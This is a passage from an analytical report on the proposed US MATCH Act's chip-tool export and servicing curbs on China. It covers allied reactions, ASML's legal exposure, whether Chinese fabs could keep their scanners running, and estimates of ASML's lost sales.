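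On 26 November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that his main priority was to get the MATCH Act out of the US defence bill (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article citing Reuters, reported that if the act became law anyway, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs*, 2026). Sjoerdsma then cut short a trip to the Gulf for two days of talks with the US government and members of Congress (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026). IO+ gave the dates as 9 and 10 December.

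EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič backed the Dutch on 30 November, after a meeting of trade ministers. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," he said, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at the meeting, and several ministers raised the matter with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer.

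Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". That may be true if leakage means illegal exports, but the sponsors' complaint is mostly about legal ones.

### Japan's position

The Japanese government has said much less about the MATCH Act and does not appear to have published an official position, so its likely response has to be inferred from its record.

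In March 2023, trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura said Japan would consider measures "in light of developments in the Netherlands" (The Japan Times, 2023). Japan announced its controls at the end of that month. Hamamoto (2026) writes in *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff* that Japan presented them as its own judgment after close consultation with Washington. Hamamoto, who runs a company that sells export-control software, expects Japan to handle the MATCH Act in the same way.

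Japan may be uncomfortable with a control aimed openly at China. An unnamed industry ministry official complained in 2023 that the US did not need to name a country when it could control the item, Verdict reported, citing Reuters. Japan could still reach a deal, because the substitute accepts any controls with "the same practical effect". It could require licences for immersion machines without naming China, then refuse the Chinese applications.

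### The case for forcing the allies' hand

The sponsors argue that years of diplomacy have left gaps in the controls. Japan and the Netherlands adopted narrower controls than the US in 2023, and the US has since asked them to align more fully with its rules. Fortune (2024) reported that by September 2024 the US was pressing them in particular to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from repairing restricted machines already in China.

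In October 2024 the House committee on China warned the Japanese embassy in a letter that the US could act alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US House China Committee Pressures for Stricter Semiconductor Regulations Targeting Japanese Companies*. The servicing gap remained two years later. Hamamoto writes that Baumgartner describes such gaps as back doors. According to 葉, Ricketts maintains that keeping advanced tools out of China is necessary to stop it building its own chip industry.

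The record supports the sponsors' argument about servicing, but diplomacy has had some successes, such as the Dutch controls on immersion machines. It is unclear how much more Washington could achieve through negotiation, partly because, according to CSIS, BIS has lost experienced staff and sharply reduced working-level contact with foreign governments.

### Whether the allies could refuse

The Netherlands and Japan could legally refuse to change their own rules. CSIS even argues that neither government can impose controls beyond those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country agreement on exports with military uses. That is hard to reconcile with the national controls both introduced in 2023. Japan's took effect less than four months after they were announced, so 240 days should be enough if the government wants to act. CSIS is more convincing when it argues that, after US tariffs and threats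 against a NATO ally, neither the Dutch nor the Japanese public is inclined to help Washington.

If the Netherlands refused, ASML would probably still lose the sales. The company depends on its American subsidiary, on US suppliers and on customers with fabs in the United States, so it would have strong reasons to obey US rules even if the Dutch government denounced them. The Netherlands would mainly lose its say over licences. It might also invite American tariffs, or a threat to withhold weapons and intelligence, which CSIS lists among European fears. Agreeing, however, would expose it to Chinese retaliation. Japan already knows this risk. In June 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*).

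The allies have some leverage. American fabs need ASML's machines too, so Washington could not cut off Cymer lasers altogether without hurting its own chipmakers. The EU also has an anti-coercion law that allows tariffs and other trade measures against a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. French President Emmanuel Macron seemed to hint at such a response on 2 December, when he called for solidarity with any member state under such pressure.

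A second EU law, the blocking statute, can forbid European companies from complying with listed foreign laws, but it has a poor record. When the US restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, many European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing the American market. ASML would face a similar choice if the EU listed the MATCH Act.

The Dutch request for non-enforcement may be more likely to succeed. An unnamed senior European official, whom 葉 cites, said the White House told the EU that the bill was Congress's initiative. An administration that wanted calm relations with Beijing could write the rules slowly or interpret them narrowly, though it would have to explain itself to Congress.

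### Obeying three governments at once

US and Dutch law would not normally conflict. A Dutch licence allows ASML to export a machine but does not require it to, so the company could obey both governments by not shipping. A conflict would arise only if the EU used its blocking statute.

Chinese law is the harder problem, because rules from 2021 let China's commerce ministry order people and companies in China not to comply with a foreign law that unjustifiably restricts their dealings with a third country. A US law that stops a Dutch company from serving a Chinese fab closely fits that description. Once the ministry issues an order, Chinese customers can sue those who comply with the foreign law anyway. IO+ names these rules as a legal risk for ASML if it had to stop servicing machines in China.

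ASML could probably decline new orders without much legal trouble. Breaking existing service contracts would be riskier, especially for its subsidiary and engineers in China. If Beijing told ASML to continue the service and Washington refused a licence, ASML could not fully obey both. It would have to seek an exemption from one side or accept a penalty.

ASML's legal position might be better if the Dutch government adopted the controls itself. ASML would then be obeying Dutch law on Dutch exports, and China's rules about third countries would less clearly apply. Beijing could still punish ASML under its other laws, but it would probably direct more of its anger at the Dutch government.

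## Bernstein's argument that the bill would freeze Chinese chipmaking

Bernstein, an investment research firm, argued in an April 2026 note that the MATCH Act would effectively cap China's capacity to make advanced-node chips. The fullest public account of the note appears to be AllMind's *Can the MATCH Act trap China's semiconductor ambitions?*, a machine-written summary of an Investing.com article. The summary does not name Bernstein's analysts, and the market commentary below it is AllMind's own.

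Bernstein assessed the bill as Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April. AllMind's summary of the note mentions an absolute ban on selling immersion DUV machines to China, a 150-day deadline for the Netherlands and Japan, and restrictions on five companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. The substitute later that month changed all of these terms. Rallies' *MATCH Act Threatens Applied Materials’ Chinese Sales with DUV Ban, Service Freeze* describes the bill in much the same way, without crediting Bernstein, and adds that it would allow no case-by-case exceptions.

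Bernstein claimed that China's advanced capacity would stay at its current level, and that a freeze on repairs and support would make existing tools nearly impossible to maintain. These claims do not fit together well. A ban on sales alone might keep capacity at its current level, but an effective ban on servicing would reduce it, because fabs could not maintain their tools.

By contrast, The Economist's *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) predicts that the bill will harm companies such as ASML "and achieve little". In a separate note on Huawei's chip roadmap, Bernstein recommended SMIC's shares and expected sustained demand for SMIC's most advanced DUV production. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that SMIC's machines will soon fail, unless Bernstein thought the bill was unlikely to take effect in its April form.

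For Bernstein's argument to work, four things have to be true:

1. China cannot add advanced capacity without new immersion machines.
2. China cannot soon build such machines itself.
3. The machines it has need their makers' engineers, parts and software.
4. The US and its allies would enforce the ban in full.

### The machines already in China

China has roughly 350 immersion scanners (lithography machines that expose a wafer by sweeping it and the mask past the lens). Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported 343, apparently including 270 ASML machines that can make 7 nm chips. That count seems to come from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which is tagged in WinFuture's story on the stockpile, *Großeinkauf* (2026). @lithos_graphein (2026), an anonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography, estimates in *Lithography War*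 that China has 350, worth more than $25 billion. A figure of 600 that circulated in 2023 was a mistranslation. It was ASML's target for yearly DUV production worldwide, according to a correction in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023).

Many of these scanners are nearly new. China bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022 and 90 in 2024, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, congressional testimony by McGuire (2025), a former White House official who helped develop US export controls. Chinese fabs may not have installed all of them yet. CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

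China's advanced logic production probably needs only a small part of this fleet. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, reports in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. The dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on immersion machines. If a fab used immersion machines for every step and exposed twelve critical layers four times each, these figures imply roughly 116 exposures per wafer.

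SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* put SMIC's 7 nm capacity at close to 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. That many wafers would need about 28 million exposures. The think tank gives a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million exposures a year per machine, so about 23 machines running at half that rate could do the work. Even if SMIC's capacity has since tripled, it would need only around 70 of the 270 capable machines. The number may be lower still, because fabs can print coarser layers on dry machines, and China has plenty of those. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that ASML sold most of its dry machines there in 2023 and 2024.

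So the first premise is weak, at least for logic chips. The other immersion machines are in use, many of them for older chips or memory, but the government or the companies could move some of them to advanced production. An advanced fab also needs etching, deposition and inspection tools, which the bill would restrict too, but China depends less on imports for these. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC, CXMT and YMTC have replaced many foreign tools with domestic ones, although not in lithography.

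The bill might make it harder to move machines between fabs. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* argues that controls on whole companies would leave groups such as SMIC less room to buy a tool for an older fab and then use it elsewhere. The argument holds for future purchases but is much weaker for machines already in China, which a company can move without a foreign supplier's help if it can install them itself.

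Output could also grow without more machines. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that as few as 20% of the chips from SMIC's 5 nm process work. If SMIC raised that to 40%, it would get twice as many usable chips from the same scanners.

The second premise is stronger, but only in the short term. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years. Chinese machines would probably be less productive than ASML's at first. But if the memory makers have enough scanners for three years of expansion, their stockpile could cover much of the wait.

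### What it takes to keep a scanner running

A scanner must align each exposure with the layer below to within a few nanometres while moving the wafer back and forth at high acceleration. Small changes in temperature or wear can spoil the alignment, so engineers constantly test and adjust the machine. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and TEL station full-time staff at fabs to do this work and replace parts. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed in July 2024 that the company had employees in Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce. The American Enterprise Institute says the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site.

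The laser is the part that wears out most predictably. It produces thousands of pulses a second by discharging electricity through a chamber of gas that includes fluorine, which slowly erodes the electrodes and contaminates the gas. A fab can refill the gas, but it eventually has to replace the whole chamber. The water film under the lens causes other problems, because the parts that hold it in place can get dirty or leave defects on the wafer.

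Etchers are simpler to maintain. The plasma that cuts the wafer also wears away the inside of the machine, so fabs regularly open the chamber, clean it and replace the rings that surround the wafer. Many fabs already do this themselves, and independent suppliers make the rings. Power supplies and electrostatic chucks are harder to replace.

The intervals below are approximate and depend on how heavily a fab uses the machine.

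| Work | How often | What a Chinese fab could probably do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner test exposures and calibration | Every few days | Most of it, as long as the software works |
| Laser gas refill | Every few weeks | All of it |
| Laser chamber replacement | About once a year on a busy machine | The swap, if it can get a chamber |
| Parts around the water film and wafer | Frequent cleaning, occasional replacement | The cleaning, but precise replacements are hard to find |
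| Faults in the lens or wafer stage | Rare | Little |
| Etcher cleaning and ring replacement | Every few weeks | All of it |

The toolmakers' staff may be the easiest loss for Chinese fabs to replace. ChinaTalk found that ASML and TEL hire most of their field engineers for China locally, and that toolmakers often use subcontractors, who would also be Chinese. If the toolmakers left, fabs could hire these engineers at higher pay. But ASML also sends some specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere, who would be harder to replace.

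TRUMPF, a German company that makes lasers for ASML's EUV machines, trains ASML's employees to do more than 95% of service actions on its equipment without help, and its experts support them by telephone with the rest. China has no EUV machines, and the share for immersion machines may differ. But if a similarly small share of service actions on those machines needs outside experts, a fab could run normally for months after ASML left and then have a fault that nobody there knew how to fix.

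Parts are a bigger problem than people, according to ChinaTalk. Chinese fabs have some alternatives, since unauthorised suppliers are common in the industry and some make copies from leaked designs. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply light sources. It has supplied lasers for older Chinese lithography systems and is working on one for a 28 nm machine, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative*. Fitting such a laser to an ASML scanner would be a separate challenge, because the scanner's optics and software require light with very specific properties.

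Some fabs may already manage without American parts. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China’s first domestic immersion DUV* cites Peter Wennink, who used to run ASML, as saying that its engineers can maintain most of the machines in China but cannot use American spare parts. If this applies to Cymer's laser parts, the affected fabs must have another source, most likely Gigaphoton, which the MATCH Act is also meant to cut off.

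Software is another weak point. ChinaTalk's *Lithography* explains that many improvements in ASML's overlay came from software, and that ASML could reduce a machine's accuracy with a remote update from its factories. A fab could prevent this by disconnecting its scanners, but it would then lose future corrections and might struggle to calibrate a new part without ASML's diagnostic tools. The machines also produce data that the fabs cannot see, according to @lithos_graphein.

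A scanner without proper service may become slower or less accurate before it stops working. A worn machine might be useless for a critical layer of a 7 nm chip but still good enough for a 28 nm chip. Fabs could move it to easier work and keep their best machines for advanced chips.

@lithos_graphein thinks a service ban would backfire. If ASML had to stop servicing its scanners in China, Chinese engineers could take them apart, study the data and use what they learned to build their own. This is a real risk that the bill's supporters have to weigh, but it is less clear that taking the scanners apart would help China in the short term. Engineers can copy a simple bracket quickly, but a lens or a wafer stage depends on manufacturing skills that they cannot learn by looking at the finished part. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about EUV, where much of the knowledge comes from decades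 of testing and failure at ASML and its suppliers.

### The one-year estimate

ChinaTalk reports that "some experts", whom it does not name, think all these tools would be inoperable within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this and writes that Chinese fabs "will not screech to a halt" because of the act.

The estimate may go back to a Bloomberg report from August 2024, when the Dutch government was considering letting some of ASML's service licences expire. According to a copy on the forum SemiWiki, losing support could make "at least some" of the machines inoperable "as soon as next year". Bloomberg did not attribute this to anyone either. Others then repeated the claim in stronger forms. Tom's Hardware wrote in *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* that SMIC might lose its ability to make 7 nm and 5 nm chips in the coming year, and ChinaTalk's experts extended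 the prediction to every tool.

The argument was never tested. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) reported that the licences covering maintenance and spare parts for ASML's best immersion machines were due to expire at the end of 2024. But McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that allied companies still had staff at advanced fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei, so the Dutch must have renewed at least some licences or imposed narrower limits than Bloomberg expected. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML’s older DUV tools* says that ASML may provide basic maintenance but not upgrades that would substantially improve a machine's performance.

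McGuire comes closer than any other named source to supporting the estimate. He testified that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML's servicing, but gave no timescale. Later in his testimony, he predicted only that restrictions on servicing would cause China's advanced production to "degrade".

A freeze within a year is plausible if China cannot get laser chambers. Every busy scanner eventually needs a new one, so a complete cut-off could stop much of the fleet in a year or two once spares ran out. A freeze that fast is much less plausible if Gigaphoton keeps delivering or a Chinese company can make a substitute. ChinaTalk points out that nobody knows whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers if ASML had to stop work. They probably could not if the agencies put DUV light sources on the chokepoint list.

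### What happened when US engineers left

China has already faced a partial service ban. In October 2022 the US restricted servicing at advanced Chinese fabs, and Lam Research and other American companies quickly began to pull out their support staff, as PC Gamer's *New US sanctions see semiconductor suppliers halt business with China* reported. McGuire says US companies stopped all on-site and remote maintenance at these fabs.

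The fabs kept running. SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line, expanded its capacity and improved its yields. YMTC was especially exposed because making NAND memory requires a lot of difficult etching, which is Lam's speciality. Yet nearly four years later it was reportedly holding lithography machines for further expansion, and it would have had little use for them if its etchers had broken down.

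McGuire attributes SMIC South's success partly to tools and maintenance from US allies. ASML was still servicing the scanners, and TEL could sell and service etching and deposition tools. Chinese toolmakers were also improving. The experience since 2022 shows that Chinese fabs could cope when American companies stopped servicing etching, deposition and inspection tools, but not that they could manage without Dutch and Japanese help, which the bill would remove. No foreign supplier has yet stopped servicing their immersion machines.

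American controls nearly put one Chinese chipmaker out of business, according to McGuire. The US added Fujian Jinhua, a DRAM company, to the Entity List in 2018, when the company was still preparing to start production and had little experience to fall back on. SMIC and YMTC, by contrast, have run their tools for years and have had plenty of warning about the MATCH Act.

### Whether the ban would be complete

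Bernstein's last premise requires a lot from BIS. At a House hearing in November 2025, witnesses warned of weak enforcement and staff shortages at the agency, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China’s chipmaking* (2025). ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce the bill no more than it has to.

McGuire lists many Chinese fabs that have ties to restricted companies but are not on the Entity List. Some belong to Huawei's network and sit across the street from listed fabs. A countrywide control would make their unlisted status matter less for immersion scanners, but these fabs could still order ordinary equipment and pass it on.

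New scanners would be fairly easy to stop, because ASML and Nikon would have a great deal to lose by breaking the rules and each machine is large and needs expert installation. Parts are harder to control. The bill lets foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, keep buying immersion machines, so scanner parts would probably continue to enter the country legally. Someone could then divert parts from these fabs, including a laser chamber, which fits in a single crate.

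Chinese fabs would also have up to 300 days to prepare under the substitute, and the Commerce Department could do little to limit shipments of parts that were still legal during that time. There does not seem to be a public estimate of how many spare parts China already has.

### An illustrative fleet of 100 scanners

To see how much depends on parts, suppose a Chinese company has 100 working scanners and buys no more. Each year, 30% of those still working develop a fault that requires a part the company would normally get from the scanner's maker. All the figures in this example are invented.

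Under a full service ban, the company gets none of these parts. If it retires every broken scanner, the number left after n years is 100 × 0.7ⁿ. But it can strip some broken scanners to repair others. If each stripped scanner provides enough parts to repair two more, the company can scrap 10 of the first 30 that break and repair the other 20, so it loses 10% of its fleet a year instead of 30%.

Under a partial ban, licensed servicing or independent suppliers fix half the faults. The remaining faults disable 15% of scanners a year because a part is unavailable. Taking parts from disabled scanners to repair others reduces the yearly loss to 5%.

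| Scanners still working after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban, no stripping | 70 | 49 | 34 | 17 |
| Full ban, with stripping | 90 | 81 | 73 | 59 |
| Partial ban, no stripping | 85 | 72 | 61 | 44 |
| Partial ban, with stripping | 95 | 90 | 86 | 77 |

If every scanner prints the same number of good wafers, output falls in proportion to these numbers. It would probably fall faster under a full ban, because the surviving machines would be less well calibrated. If each surviving machine made 10% fewer good wafers, output with stripping would be 81% of its original level after one year and 53% after five.

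Production of advanced chips might fall later than production of older ones. Suppose the company needs 60 of its scanners for advanced chips and uses the other 40 for older chips. If it can move machines and staff between its fabs, it could keep 60 scanners making advanced chips for almost five years under a full ban with stripping. Without stripping, it would have fewer than 60 in less than a year and a half. During that time, advanced capacity could look frozen, much as Bernstein predicts, while production of older chips shrank.

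The example may overstate how useful stripping is, because it is based on scanners failing for different reasons. A machine with a broken stage, for instance, can supply a good laser to another. If all the scanners need new laser chambers at about the same time, the scrapped machines will contain only worn-out ones. The company would then be closer to the table's top row, or below it if chambers fail more often than the assumed 30% a year. A supply of laser chambers from Gigaphoton or a Chinese company would help more than any number of spare lenses.

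### The softer servicing rule

The later House texts make little difference to Bernstein's claim about capacity. They keep the presumption against sales of immersion machines to Chinese-owned fabs, and the main reasons to doubt that the bill would cap capacity are still that China has a large fleet of machines and can use it differently.

The claim about maintenance becomes much weaker, because the agencies would no longer have to refuse servicing licences. They could impose something like the partial ban in the example, or allow close to normal service for fabs that make older chips.

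Licensing authorities could approve most applications and still halt many scanners by refusing a few important parts, such as laser chambers. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who then ran US export controls, said Washington was asking allies to stop "servicing of those key components" and was working out with them which servicing mattered, according to TrendForce (2024). Authorities could take the same approach under the MATCH Act and count laser chambers as key components.

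If the Dutch government kept resisting and refused to write matching rules, the outright US ban on exports to the restricted plants would also cover spare parts. SMIC's advanced fabs could then lose all their Dutch parts, even though the House texts leave room for servicing licences.

The US could also restrict servicing without the bill. McGuire has proposed that BIS treat every advanced fab on the Entity List as likely to have obtained equipment illegally or to be making chips illegally. BIS could then require licences for servicing under General Prohibition 10.

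Bernstein's original claim could hold again under the Senate's version of the bill. @lithos_graphein writes that the version in the Senate's defence bill would cut off servicing of immersion scanners. If that text includes the April bill's policy of denial and survives negotiations with the House, ASML's engineers would have to leave Chinese-owned fabs, and how long the scanners there kept running would depend on how long their laser chambers last.

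## How much of ASML's business is at risk

ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its sales in 2026, or roughly €8.9 billion. Under the MATCH Act, ASML would lose most of those sales but not all, because every House version would still let it sell some products to some customers in China. By a rough calculation, it would lose €4.9 billion to €8.5 billion a year, or 11% to 19% of revenue, if it could not sell the machines elsewhere.

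### China's share of sales

Published figures for ASML's dependence on China differ mostly because some count only machines and others include servicing. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives total net sales of €32.7 billion. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* attributes €8.2 billion of this to servicing and upgrading machines that customers already owned, which leaves €24.5 billion for machine sales. TrendForce makes clear that the widely quoted 33% is China's share of machine sales alone. Caixin Global (2026) wrongly calls it a share of revenue.

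China therefore bought about €8.1 billion of machines in 2025. Servicing in China is usually estimated to bring in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year (€0.9 billion to €1.3 billion, with the euro at about $1.15), according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Machines and servicing together come to €9.0 billion to €9.4 billion, or 27% to 29% of ASML's total sales. The reported figures of 29% to 30% for China are therefore almost certainly shares of total sales. If they are right, servicing and upgrades in China brought in about €1.4 billion to €1.7 billion, a little more than the usual estimate.

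ASML's forecast that China will make up about 20% of sales in 2026 also refers to total sales, so it should be compared with 29% or 30%, not 33%. Even then, the drop in percentage terms makes the China business look weaker than it is. ASML raised its sales outlook three times during 2026 while its forecast for China's share stayed at about 20%, so expected sales to China in euros kept growing. The January outlook comes from Quartr, the April one from DutchNews.nl's *ASML lifts sales forecast by billions as AI outruns supply* (2026), and the July figures from ASML's second-quarter results (ASML, 2026). The October figures come from 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), a machine-written summary of the third-quarter results.

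| Outlook issued | Total sales expected in 2026 | 20% of that |
|---|---|---|
| January | €34–39 billion | €6.8–7.8 billion |
| April | €36–40 billion | €7.2–8.0 billion |
| July | €43–45 billion | €8.6–9.0 billion |
| October | €44–45 billion | €8.8–9.0 billion |

In July finance chief Roger Dassen said that China's share was lower than in recent years but that sales there were increasing in absolute terms, Euronext reported. Sales in China are above the January forecast but look flat or slightly down from 2025, unless China's final share exceeds 21%. They have not fallen steeply, although ASML (2025) said in October 2025 that it expected them to "decline significantly".

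The quarterly figures, which cover machines only, are more uneven. In the last quarter of 2025, China accounted for 36% of machine sales, or about €2.7 billion of the €7.6 billion total given in AllMind's *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*. In the first quarter of 2026 the share fell to 19%, or about €1.2 billion, according to masukngab.pages.dev's *ASML, Takes*, a repost of uncertain origin. With its second- and third-quarter results, ASML repeated that China would provide about 20% of total sales over the full year.

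### What ASML sells in China

ASML does not appear to publish its Chinese sales by type of machine, but its worldwide sales of each type put an upper limit on its sales to China. According to *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits* (Roy, 2026), immersion DUV made up 42% of ASML's machine sales in 2025 and all dry machines together made up 7%. That comes to about €10.3 billion for immersion and €1.7 billion for dry. Inspection and measurement tools brought in another €0.8 billion. The rest was EUV, which China cannot buy.

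China's €8.1 billion must therefore have gone on immersion machines, dry machines and inspection tools. Even if Chinese fabs had bought every dry machine and inspection tool that ASML sold worldwide, they would still have spent €5.5 billion on immersion machines, or 69% of the total. If they had bought two-thirds of them, immersion would have come to €6.4 billion, or 79%.

IO+ puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026, or about €5 billion a year, which points towards the low end. That figure is too low to cover everything ASML sold in China, so it may leave out dry machines or some buyers.

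| Part of the China business | Sales in 2025 (estimated) | April bill | Substitute and June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | €5.5–8.1 billion | Refused for all Chinese-owned fabs | Presumption of denial for all Chinese-owned fabs |
| Dry DUV | Up to €1.7 billion | Refused for a very wide group of plants, including all those of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | Presumption of denial for advanced-node plants and a narrower group of others |
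| Inspection and measurement | Up to €0.8 billion | As for dry DUV, but refused for all Chinese-owned fabs if the tool is in a listed export category | As for dry DUV, but with a presumption of denial for all Chinese-owned fabs if the tool is in a listed export category |
| Servicing | €0.9–1.7 billion | Refused at the covered plants, and for immersion machines in other Chinese-owned fabs | Licence needed in the same cases, but the agencies may grant it |

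Immersion machines are the largest part of the business, and the House versions of the bill treat them almost identically. The sponsors' April changes therefore helped ASML less than they helped companies that sell etching or deposition tools. ASML mainly gained a chance to keep its servicing income and to keep selling dry machines to more of the fabs that make older chips.

### A low and a high estimate

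The calculation below starts from the middle of ASML's October outlook for 2026 and assumes €1.1 billion of servicing in China. The low case follows the substitute and assumes that the authorities grant servicing licences, that 70% of the machines are immersion, and that a tenth of those go to foreign-owned fabs such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's, which would remain exempt. It also assumes that ASML keeps all its sales of dry machines and inspection tools, which is generous because the substitute would restrict what ASML can sell to plants such as SMIC's advanced fabs.

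The high case is closer to the April bill. It assumes that immersion machines make up 90% of the machines and that ASML loses all of those sales, half its other machine sales and all its servicing. This is deliberately pessimistic, because no House version would stop sales to existing foreign-owned fabs.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's revenue in 2026 | €44.5 billion | €44.5 billion |
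| China, at 20% | €8.9 billion | €8.9 billion |
| Machines, after taking off servicing | €7.8 billion | €7.8 billion |
| Immersion machines | €5.5 billion | €7.0 billion |
| Immersion sales lost | €4.9 billion | €7.0 billion |
| Other machine sales lost | None | €0.4 billion |
| Servicing lost | None | €1.1 billion |
| **Total sales lost** | **€4.9 billion (11%)** | **€8.5 billion (19%)** |
| Gross profit lost, at a 56% margin | €2.7 billion | €4.8 billion |

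Profit would fall by a larger percentage than sales, because ASML would save the cost of building the machines it could no longer sell but would still have to pay for research and administration. It spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, and sales and administration were costing about €0.3 billion a quarter. If these costs come to €6 billion in 2026, ASML's operating profit will be around €19 billion. The low case would cut that by about 14% and the high case by about 25%. The 56% margin is an average for the whole company, so profit would fall further if immersion machines have a higher margin than the rest of the business.

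These are annual losses based on 2026 sales, and ASML would not incur them for some time. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, 2028 would be the first full year under the new rules.

### Published estimates

Two other figures for ASML's possible losses are circulating. One is roughly 13% to 15% of revenue, within the range above. With China at 20% of sales, that implies ASML would lose 65% to 75% of its business there. It would lose about that much if it lost its immersion sales to Chinese-owned fabs and kept nearly everything else.

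The other estimate comes from *Het Financieele Dagblad*, which said in October 2026 that up to $9 billion of sales was at risk, according to IO+. IO+ describes the figure as ASML's total Chinese sales but does not give the newspaper's assumptions. At $1.15 to the euro, $9 billion is €7.8 billion, while 20% of ASML's October outlook is about €8.9 billion, or $10 billion. The newspaper may have used an older forecast, since 20% of the April outlook is about $9 billion.

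The $9 billion is best read as a ceiling, because IO+ describes a bill with a 150-day deadline that would end all deliveries and servicing in China. The April version has the same deadline and would also end servicing, but even it would let ASML supply existing foreign-owned fabs and sell dry machines to some Chinese ones. IO+ gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual estimate of ASML's loss, which is much too low for any House version because it counts only servicing, not machine sales.

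### Could AI chipmakers take the machines instead?

ASML cannot make enough machines to meet demand, so it might sell the machines that would have gone to China to other customers. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) attributes the shortage to demand from AI. ASML planned to raise its capacity for both standard EUV and immersion DUV machines by about 30% in 2027. Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) mentions a possible further 30% in 2028. Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) reports that ASML said in October its planned capacity would still fall short of demand in both years. 金融界 reports that some customers have begun discussing orders for 2029 and 2030.

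China also accounts for a smaller share of ASML's backlog (orders it has accepted but not yet delivered) than of its recent sales. TrendForce reported at the start of 2026 that China's share of the backlog was about 20%. However, most of the other 80% of orders would not offset lost Chinese sales, because ASML was going to fill them anyway. ASML can make up the loss only by selling to customers who would otherwise have had to wait or go without.

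Suppose ASML makes 100 immersion machines in 2026 and sells half of them to China. (China's share by value was at least 54% in 2025 and has probably fallen since.) A 30% expansion would allow 130 machines in 2027. If China still bought 50, ASML would have 80 for other customers. If those customers wanted 105, they would be 25 short. A ban on sales to China would free 50 machines, but the other customers would buy only 25 of them.

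ASML would therefore recover half its lost immersion sales in this example. To recover all of them, other customers would have to want 130 machines, 2.6 times what they bought the year before. ASML has said that demand exceeds its capacity, but it apparently hasn't said by how much for immersion machines alone. The shortage could be mostly in EUV machines, and losing Chinese orders would not relieve that.

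Still, customers outside China are buying far more. In 2025 they spent about €4.8 billion on ASML's non-EUV machines. According to 金融界, ASML expects worldwide sales of these machines to grow by about 20% in 2026, to roughly €15.5 billion. If China accounts for €7.8 billion of that, customers elsewhere will spend about €7.7 billion, 60% more than in 2025. Another increase of that size would replace most of the sales lost in the low case.

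A machine meant for China would not always suit another buyer. Because of the Dutch restrictions on newer models, Chinese fabs now mostly buy the older NXT:1980i. A fab making chips for cars might want one, but a company making memory for AI systems would probably prefer a newer, more accurate machine.

If ASML knew about the ban early enough, it could use the same factory space and staff to build newer models, which sell for more. It would have more trouble with machines that were already finished when the ban began, but the substitute allows 240 days, in which ASML could deliver most of them.

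The table combines this with the two cases above. It assumes that ASML sells the machines for the same price elsewhere.

| Lost immersion machines sold elsewhere | Sales lost, low case | Sales lost, high case |
|---|---|---|
| None | €4.9 billion (11%) | €8.5 billion (19%) |
| Half | €2.5 billion (6%) | €5.0 billion (11%) |
| All | None | €1.5 billion (3%) |

The middle row seems the most realistic while the AI boom lasts. If chipmakers cut their spending, ASML would be much closer to the top row, losing its Chinese customers while orders fell elsewhere. China is valuable to ASML partly because its fabs also buy for domestic reasons. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said in October that Chinese investment in new fabs should support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper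 Global Times.

### Early buying

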